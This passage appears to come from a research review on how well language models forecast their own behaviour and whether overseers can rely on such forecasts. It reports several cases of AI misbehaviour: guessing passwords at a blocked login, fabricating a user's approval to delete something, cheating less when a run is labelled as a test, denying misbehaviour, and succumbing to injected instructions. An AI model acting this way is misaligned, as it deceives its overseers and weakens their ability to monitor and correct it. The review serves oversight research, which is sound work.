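The agent should attempt the tasks in separate contexts, without any of these lists. A list of steps might help it succeed, which would make an optimistic forecast look accurate for the wrong reason. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method that makes success more likely by splitting a task into the smallest possible subtasks and correcting errors along the way. Researchers should also check discrimination, meaning whether the forecasts are higher for tasks the agent completes than for tasks it fails, because a long list may just lower all the forecasts equally.

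### Immune neglect and later reasoning

People recover from bad news partly by explaining it away, and they do not foresee that they will. A model can make a similar error without having feelings if some process between the forecast and the act changes the act in a consistent direction and the forecast doesn't account for it.

Self-justification is one human bias that might explain some of these errors. In *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025), GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rated him. The prompt urged it to ignore the essay and give its true attitude, but its ratings still moved towards the side it had argued. They moved further when the prompt had said it could freely choose which essay to write. People do the same in such experiments, supposedly because they need to justify a choice they made themselves. GPT-4o may have some similar process, or it may have learned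 how people respond from accounts of these experiments. The study shows an effect that a model might overlook when forecasting its own attitudes, but it did not test whether GPT-4o overlooks it, because the researchers did not ask it to predict its rating beforehand.

Reasoning before a decision is a more common process. Naphade and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's forecasts of the verdicts it would reach after reasoning were closer to those verdicts than its immediate answers were. This counts against complete neglect of the effect of reasoning, though merely cautious forecasts would have scored well too.

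Some errors of this kind are unavoidable, because a forecast made before the reasoning starts cannot take account of which path the model will happen to follow. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) had models begin reasoning about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times from each beginning. The answers depended partly on the beginning. They also generally predicted the model's decisions after the same beginning better than its decisions after a different one.

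Researchers should therefore look for forecasts that are wrong on average. Suppose a model recommends surgery in 80% of its immediate answers and in 50% of its answers after reasoning. A forecast of 50% for the answers after reasoning is correct, even though it doesn't identify which of them will recommend surgery. A forecast of 80% would suggest that the model had neglected the effect of reasoning.

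In people, the process also works largely unnoticed. Something in a model might likewise affect what it does without appearing in its reports, as in an experiment from *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026). Researchers steered a model with a pattern for pain, let it press buttons, some of which did harm, for instance by deleting files, and then asked about its state. After harmful presses, the model named pain in 5.8% of reports when the pattern was active, and in 15.2% when it read the same transcript without the pattern. Because these reports came after the act, they are evidence about what the model notices, not what it can foresee.

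A search found no study that asked a model to predict its own self-justification. The job experiment on rejected applicants suggests how to run one. Some fresh copies of GPT-4o would forecast how they would rate Putin after an essay they had chosen to write and after an essay they had been told to write. Other copies would write the essays and then rate Putin. If GPT-4o shows immune neglect, the two forecasts should be nearly the same even though the actual ratings differ.

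That result could also mean that the model had no way of knowing how such essays affect its ratings. People overlook their ability to recover even though they have recovered many times, whereas a model starts with no record of its past reactions. To find out, the researchers should show the model how essays on ten other politicians changed its ratings, and then ask again. If its forecast for Putin is now right, it had lacked information. If it still ignores the effect, while another model given the same record predicts it correctly, the error resembles immune neglect much more closely.

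### Projection bias and the present context

A hungry shopper overestimates how much food they will want later. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of hunger is the content of its context. Let $b(s)$ be how often a model does something in context $s$. Loewenstein and colleagues' formula then applies, with behaviour in place of enjoyment. The forecast $f(s' \mid s)$, made in context $s$ about context $s'$, lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $b(s')$ to $b(s)$.

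Suppose a model gives in to 10% of users at the start of a conversation and 50% at the end of a long, friendly one. At the end of one of these friendly conversations, someone asks how often it would give in at the start of a new conversation. The correct forecast is 10%, but if $\alpha$ is 0.5, the model will forecast 30%.

#### Earlier text changes later answers

A model can make this error only if its context affects its behaviour, and plenty of evidence shows that it does. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 an anxiety questionnaire designed for people, with scores from 20 to 80. Its average score was 30.8 at baseline, 67.8 when a description of a traumatic experience, such as an ambush, came before each question, and 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed the description. The researchers use "anxiety"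 as a metaphor for these answers, and they did not measure any later decisions.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views and measured their decisions in tasks where the choice of a tool implied a view. The models then debated moral and safety questions with another model, or read long political texts, before answering again. The table shows how often their answers changed.

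| Model | Stated view, after debate | Choice of action, after debate | Stated view, after reading | Choice of action, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

Models' views and actions did not always change equally often. Someone testing for projection bias therefore has to measure the behaviour being forecast, and cannot infer it from a change in the model's views.

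Models can also drift from their usual character without anyone trying to persuade them. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded the activations of Qwen 3 32B in conversations of up to 15 turns. The activations moved far from the usual assistant pattern when the user discussed emotional problems or AI self-awareness, but only slightly during coding and writing. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports substantial drift in some models during coding too. The two results are compatible, because *ContextEcho* tested 23 models and used far longer coding sessions, including one with 9,643 steps. However, many of these models were continuing a session that another system had produced, so they might drift less in their own sessions.

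An assigned persona can change what a model says about itself without changing what it does. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) told models to be agreeable. The models then rated themselves as much more agreeable but were hardly more likely to adopt a user's opinion on a moral dilemma. Such a persona would be a poor way to test for projection bias, because the test needs a context that changes behaviour.

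#### Why this is not enough

These studies measured what a model said or did in a given context, without asking it to predict what it would do in another. Even straight after reading about an ambush, GPT-4 might have correctly predicted that it would score about 31 in a fresh conversation. Similarly, knowing that a shopper is hungry doesn't establish that they will buy more than they will want later.

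*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test. The researchers gave 11 models a questionnaire about their intentions, then measured their behaviour in the same conversation or in a separate one. For giving in to other people's opinions, stated intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.47 in the same conversation and −0.07 in a separate one. This looks like an extreme case of projection bias, since the models' answers correlated with their behaviour only in the conversation where they gave them.

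But the influence probably ran in the opposite direction to projection bias, in which the forecast moves towards the behaviour. The questionnaire seems to have moved the models' later behaviour towards their answers. Their intentions were similar in the two versions of the experiment (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one version was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−0.02). For honesty, which the researchers measured by how well a model's confidence held up, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, so the problem does not affect every kind of behaviour.

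If models project from the present prompt, they should predict too rarely that a change to it would alter their answer. Before the training described in *Would this change your answer?*, the large Qwen model made this error, but the small one predicted a different answer too often. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models could not reliably name a change to the input that was both minimal and enough to flip their answer. Models evidently know little about how they would respond to other inputs, but they do not consistently err by predicting that their answer would stay the same.

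#### A crossed experiment

Several searches found no direct test of projection bias in a language model. The snack study in Amsterdam offers a good design, because it compared hungry and full people's choices for the same later occasion. Researchers could find two contexts, $A$ and $B$, in which a model behaves differently, and ask it in each to forecast its behaviour in a third context, $T$. Then

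$$\alpha=\frac{f(T\mid A)-f(T\mid B)}{b(A)-b(B)}.$$

If the model gives in 50% of the time in $A$ and 10% in $B$, and its forecasts for $T$ are 25% and 15%, then $\alpha$ is 0.25. Asking for the forecast could change the behaviour, as the questionnaire seems to have done. Copying each conversation before asking would prevent this.

A model might also give a higher number after a friendly conversation just because the text is full of agreement. To separate this from projection, the researchers need a context that produces different behaviour from what its wording suggests. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) mentions a possible example, a finding by Baltaji and colleagues that instructions encouraging models to debate one another made the models' personas less stable. After such instructions, a model that echoes the wording should predict that it will stand firm,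 while one that projects from its behaviour should predict that it will waver.

### Imitation of human text

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they may reproduce human errors without having the processes behind them. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B copy human choices described to them. They told the models that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, were worth the same, and that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. This preference isn't evidence that people like Tenits more, since 28 Tenits are worth more than 26 Tanas. But the models then favoured Tenits in their own choices, about as strongly as when they were told that people preferred 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas.

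The models also copied behaviour that the text they read called a bias. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. When GPT-4o had read nothing beforehand, its choices between bets implied that it gave losses 1.09 times the weight of gains. This figure was 1.79 after it read the abstract of a paper that put the human figure at 1.96, and 1.04 after it read an abstract that put the human figure at 1.07. In another experiment, a made-up study of 43 people influenced the models about as much as one of 10,583 people.

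The copying had limits. In a separate test of the two currencies, where people really did prefer one, 37.5% of runs followed that preference when doing so did not reduce the expected winnings, and 17.0% when it halved them. The prompts with abstracts also told the models to use only the information provided, so some of the copying came from following that instruction. Most importantly, the prompts described the human behaviour to the models. Yechiam and Tarabeih infer that descriptions of bias in the training data have a similar effect, but did not test this.

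Training on human text does not always lead to human errors. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), models forecast the next values in a series of numbers. Smaller models made human-like errors. The forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to correct in the short term but showed human-like errors in the longer term. All these models date from about 2024, and none of the forecasts was about the model itself.

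An AI system that imitates people can even make the opposite error. People underestimate how long their tasks will take, but a system that works much faster than they do will overestimate its own running time if it repeats their estimates.

Researchers could test imitation directly by fine-tuning one copy of a model on invented reports that AI agents finish tasks sooner than they predict, and another copy on invented reports that they finish later. If each copy's forecasts shifted towards the error described in its reports, descriptions of a bias would be enough to produce it. Researchers would have to measure running times again after the training, in case the agents had also started to work differently.

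### Favourable self-description and missing information

Training could also reward a model for describing itself favourably. Han and colleagues compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The trained versions described themselves as more agreeable and much less neurotic. This result is consistent with such a reward, but the training may also have changed how the models behave, which would make the new descriptions partly accurate.

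AI systems can describe themselves favourably without a human wish for self-esteem. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models associated themselves with good things and favoured job candidates and technologies linked to them. The preference depended on which model they took themselves to be, so it can't have come from knowledge of their own merits. Researchers could test forecasts the same way, by telling a model that it is a different model and asking how often it would lie. If its forecasts then favour the model it is told it is, the bias comes from identifying with that model.

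A bias towards self-flattery fits models' denials of misbehaviour but not their time estimates, because an estimate six times too long makes a model look slow. Missing information explains the time estimates better, and it also explains part of the denials, since the flattering shift shrank when Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact questions.

When a forecaster lacks information, the direction of its errors depends on the default it starts from. When a model estimates how long a task will take it, the default may be the time a person would need, which makes the estimate too long. When it estimates how often it will lie or break rules, the default may be how a good assistant ought to behave, which makes the estimate too low. Both errors could therefore have the same cause, even though the first makes the model look worse than it is and the second makes it look better. If so, telling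 the model its measured speed and its measured rate of lying in similar situations should shrink both errors. If its time estimates improved but it still denied that it would lie or break rules, the denials would need a separate explanation, and the leading candidate would be training that rewards a favourable self-description.

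## Whether overseers can rely on self-forecasts

An overseer is anyone responsible for what an AI system does, such as a manager who gives it work or a developer who decides whether to release it. The accuracy an overseer needs from a self-forecast depends on how they will use it.

| Decision | What the forecast has to get right | The costly mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks to delegate | Which tasks are likelier to succeed | Accepting many tasks that fail |
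| What to test before release | Which behaviours are worth a look | Skipping a test because the model denied the behaviour |
| Whether "I would not do that" is reassuring | That the rate is close to zero, even where nobody has tested | Releasing a model that does it |

### Which tasks to delegate

Suppose an agent would succeed at 35 out of 100 tasks. Each success adds 1 to the payoff and each failure subtracts 1, so a task is worth delegating if its chance of success is above 50%. The table compares three invented forecasters.

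| Forecast | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% for every task | 35 | 65 | −30 |
| 35% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 50% for 60% of the successes and 30% of the failures | 21 | 19.5 | +1.5 |

Lowering the uniform forecast from 73% to 35% avoids the loss, but it cannot produce a gain because it still treats every task alike. A gain requires discrimination, and even then it may be small. If a forecaster approves a share $t$ of the successes and a share $f$ of the failures, the result is

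$$35t-65f,$$

which is positive only if $t/f$ is above 1.86. In the example, it is 2. If each failure cost 5 instead of 1, $t/f$ would have to be above 9.3.

Correcting a bias can still raise profits when the forecasts already distinguish successes from failures to some extent. In Barkan and colleagues' contract game, Claude Sonnet 3.5 earned more mainly by accepting fewer contracts. An overseer can get the same benefit by using past results to decide how high the forecast chance of success must be to accept a contract.

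The figures of 73% and 35% come from GPT-5.2 Codex's reviews of its own patches. Kaddour and colleagues found that a statistical correction cut the calibration error of those reviews from 0.42 to 0.01 but left them no better at separating good patches from bad. Across all the models and methods in the study, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher. An overseer who checked only the work with low estimates would miss most of the failures.

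### What to test before release

A forecast can help a developer choose what to test even if it is inaccurate, because the test will then measure the behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test in which a login screen blocked the task and the model had no password. Every Claude model tested tried to guess one in every run. Staff had noticed the problem while reviewing training records, but a model's warning that it might guess passwords would have been enough to suggest the test, even if its estimate of the rate was far off.

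Overseers can more safely use a model's self-forecasts to add tests than to drop them. Models very often deny that they would misbehave, and overseers who skip a test because of a false denial could miss a dangerous behaviour.

If the developer has already measured other models in the same situations, their average usually predicts a model's behaviour better than its own forecast does. When Blandfort and Pawar combined the two, the combination did about as well for each behaviour as the better of the two alone, so the self-forecast added little where the average already worked. Self-forecasts could be most useful for new tools and unusual settings, where no other models have been measured, but nobody has tested them there.

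### "I would not do that"

A model's denial that it would misbehave is reassuring only if models that would misbehave rarely deny it. Suppose 10 out of 100 models would leak confidential data under pressure. All 90 safe models say they would not, and so do 9 of the 10 unsafe ones. Of the 99 denials, 9 are false, so a denial lowers the estimated chance that a model would leak data from 10% to 9.1%. An admission is much more informative here, because only an unsafe model makes one. Real models can also admit to things they don't do, so overseers still need to test admissions.

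Blandfort and Pawar advise against treating a model's "I would not" as reassurance. Where the model's behaviour cannot be measured, they recommend using the measured behaviour of a similar model, or asking the model about AI agents in general, a question that gets less flattering answers.

For rare behaviour, even an almost perfect forecast may not be good enough. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the model needed a user's approval to delete something and made up a quotation from the user giving it. Anthropic found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions. A forecast of "I would not do that" would have been right more than 99.99% of the time, but ten million completions could include up to 1,000 violations. If a single violation could do serious damage, the overseer needs to know whether the rate is one in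 ten thousand or one in ten million. Blandfort and Pawar asked models for a whole number out of 100, which cannot express that difference.

### Why a good record may not carry over

A model's record of correct forecasts gives an overseer little evidence about rare events. If a model predicts that it will never break a rule and then doesn't break it in 300 runs, its true violation rate could still be about 1%, since a model with that rate would complete 300 runs without a violation about 5% of the time. Anthropic considers some behaviours too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of test conversations, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural tests.

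A forecasting record also applies only to the system that was tested, and that system may change. Claude Sonnet 5 answered one of Blandfort and Pawar's forecasting questions when reasoning was on but refused when it was off. The software around a model can make an even bigger difference. When a safety filter flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model may answer instead. In one test, attackers hid instructions in material that a coding agent would read. The older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and the attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If Fable 5.1 had predicted that the attacks would never work on it, the prediction would have been correct for its own answers in this test but not for the product as a whole.

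#### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude models in a programming environment designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
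|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If Fable 5.2 had forecast that it would cheat 7% of the time, the forecast would have been exactly right in runs labelled as tests but 27 points too low in unlabelled runs, where it cheated 34% of the time. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results tentative. The unlabelled runs were also an obvious trap, so the rate in ordinary work may not be 34%.

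Labels may not be necessary for this to happen. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal states as well as its words. In 43% of the transcripts, they linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so the 43% does not show how much better or worse it would behave outside the audit. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned suspicions of being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

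### Ignorance or misstatement

A model that wrongly predicts a rate of 0% for some behaviour may have no better estimate, or it may have a higher estimate that it doesn't report. Both cases produce the same forecast and the same measured error, so overseers can't tell from the error alone which one occurred.

Researchers can try to distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting by changing the model's incentives. If its forecasts become accurate when the prompt rewards accuracy, the model was probably misreporting before. If they don't change, the model may be unable to forecast better, or training may have taught it to deny the behaviour whatever the prompt offers. Blandfort and Pawar tried incentives and concluded that they could not fully distinguish the two explanations. None of the question styles they tried led to generally better forecasts, which is mild evidence for ignorance.

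Probing the model's activations would not settle whether a misstatement was deliberate either. Even if a probe found a good estimate there, the model might have been unable to report it, because information can affect what a model does without being available when it describes itself.

A chain of thought in which the model estimates 20% and then decides to answer 0 would be better evidence. The absence of such reasoning is less informative if the model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 controls its reasoning more reliably than most earlier Claude models, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Mythos 5.1 was also more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when it was instructed to and the harm seemed low. That test did not involve forecasts, but it shows that a model can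 knowingly make false statements.

Whether a model misstates its future behaviour deliberately or by mistake matters little for delegation, because an overseer can correct a stable bias without knowing its cause. It matters much more for reassurance, because a model that misstates deliberately could be accurate about everything the overseer can check and wrong about the rest.

### Measuring, or asking another model

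If a behaviour is safe to bring about and common enough to count, the best alternative to asking the model for a forecast is to measure the behaviour. The test situations have to be close to the real ones, though. When Blandfort and Pawar measured models in newly written substitute situations, the results were mostly poor predictors.

An outside forecaster with better information can predict a model's behaviour better than the model itself can. For example, the system that Chen and colleagues built to predict the effects of fine-tuning did far better than the target models' own forecasts. It was right 69.7% of the time on a set in which misbehaviour increased in exactly half of the cases.

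Chen and colleagues also used the system's scores to remove suspicious examples from real training data. In most cases, models trained on the filtered data misbehaved less on multiple-choice questions. But in an audit that used open conversation, removing examples from one large set of chats was little better than keeping them all. The forecasts were about multiple-choice answers, and success there did not clearly carry over to conversation.

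A second opinion helps much less if the second model has no extra information. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 predict whether coding tasks would succeed. Before work started, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs in the finished patches, all three agreed on 44% and were right about 38% of those. Agreement between models is therefore a poor substitute for a test, at least on tasks as hard as these.

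Having a different model do the review doesn't reliably help either. GPT rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than other models' patches, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. The reviewers were overconfident in both cases.

### Predicting behaviour from activations

A probe can predict what a model will do from its activations, without anyone having to question the model. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reply. Each probe learned to predict a property of the whole reply, such as whether the model would refuse.

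Each probe made a prediction only when its confidence reached a set threshold. This threshold was the lowest confidence at which at least 90% of the probe's predictions on separate examples were correct. Otherwise, the model answered as usual. The table shows how often the probes predicted whether the model would decline to answer.

| Set of prompts | Share on which the probe made a prediction |
|---|---|
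| Questions with and without known answers (KnownUnknown) | over 15% |
| Questions with and without known answers (SelfAware) | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless requests (WildJailbreak) | 83% |

When the probe made a prediction, it was correct more than 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions like those in KnownUnknown, a probe might make about 150 predictions, get up to 15 wrong, and make no prediction for the other 850. That may be enough for an early warning, but not for reassurance about something dangerous. The probe may also have made predictions for a high share of the harmful and harmless requests partly because it detected which requests were harmful, which an outsider could also do by reading the prompt.

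Probes can also save computation. On 27 sets of classification questions, Ashok and May used the probe's prediction in place of a reasoned answer whenever the probe was confident. This reduced computation by 65% on average, and accuracy fell by less than 1.4 percentage points in the worst case. The probes did better with larger versions of Llama and somewhat worse when replies were long.

The probes were close to useless for predicting whether Llama would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Ashok and May suggest that a probe cannot detect an error if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it. But Kadavath and colleagues had some success predicting from activations whether a model knew the answer to a trivia question, so the problem may not extend to every model or kind of question. This failure is a serious weakness for delegation, because the overseer mainly wants to know whether the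 work will be right.

Another option is to read the activations repeatedly while a model reasons. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) trains probes to estimate, at each point in a chain of thought, how likely the final answer is to show a given behaviour. The estimates don't match the measured probabilities exactly, but they can show which step made the behaviour more likely. Unlike a forecast made beforehand, they can take the reasoning so far into account.

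### From small tests to rare behaviour

A developer may test 1,000 prompts and then release a model that receives billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to extrapolate from the test to the release. The method estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful reply, rather than recording only whether it did, because a prompt that almost never produces one may still do so once in a thousand attempts.

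The method then examines how this probability rises among the most dangerous prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. For large $n$, the researchers assume that

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx k\,n^{-\beta},$$

and estimate $k$ and $\beta$ from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% reach a probability of at least 0.03% and the single worst reaches 1.8%. On the logarithmic scale, these are about −8 and −4, so the distance from zero halves each time $n$ grows tenfold. If this continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will produce the behaviour about 14% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 37% of the time. The test contained no very dangerous prompt, but it still gave a warning.

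Jones and colleagues tried this with prompts asking for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly forecast the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. Their forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of just the worst, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

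The method also helped decide how to spend a testing budget. Using the forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attack prompts gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the one that was usually better. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

These forecasts assume that the prompts after release resemble those in the test. That assumption would fail if an attacker adapted to the model or users found a new purpose for it. The researchers also extrapolated to at most about a thousand times the size of the test, far less than the increase from thousands of test prompts to billions after release.

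*Importance sampling* can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability for each prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model to produce harmful replies more often, then corrects for the steering. Suppose the steered model gives a harmful reply half the time, and the original model is on average 5,000 times less likely to write those replies. The original model's rate is then about 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. A hundred steered runs would yield about 50 harmful replies, while ordinary sampling would need around 10,000 runs to find one.

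### How Anthropic uses models' reports about themselves

In its 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's tests, Anthropic lists the evidence behind its alignment assessment as behavioural tests, probes, reviews of training data, monitoring of staff use and outside testers. It does not list the model's predictions of its own conduct. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own tests, caught some recent incidents.

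Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to check a near-final draft of the assessment against the company's internal discussions, many of which the model could read. It was asked whether the draft misrepresented them or left out important concerns. Mythos 5 said the draft was accurate but objected to some omissions, including gaps in the tests for certain rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic published the review with a response and called it an experimental source of additional assurance. Mythos 5 was comparing a document about another model with written records, so the review was not a self-forecast, and Anthropic's staff could check its claims against the same records.

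Anthropic relies more on self-reports when assessing the welfare of Mythos 5.1. In repeated automated interviews, the model very consistently rated its circumstances as mildly positive. But a model that had learned to give positive answers would be consistent too, and such ratings are only weakly related to other measures of a model's state. Mythos 5.1 itself often noted that it might answer positively only because of its training. Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, compares self-reports with behaviour and with probes for emotion concepts.

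The comparison is useful only as long as nobody trains the model to do well on it. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, thezvi warns that Anthropic could end up optimising the self-reports and the internal representations of emotion instead of the welfare they are meant to measure. Self-forecasts carry the same risk, because a developer who rewarded a model for predicting that it would behave well would get more reassuring forecasts whether or not its behaviour improved.
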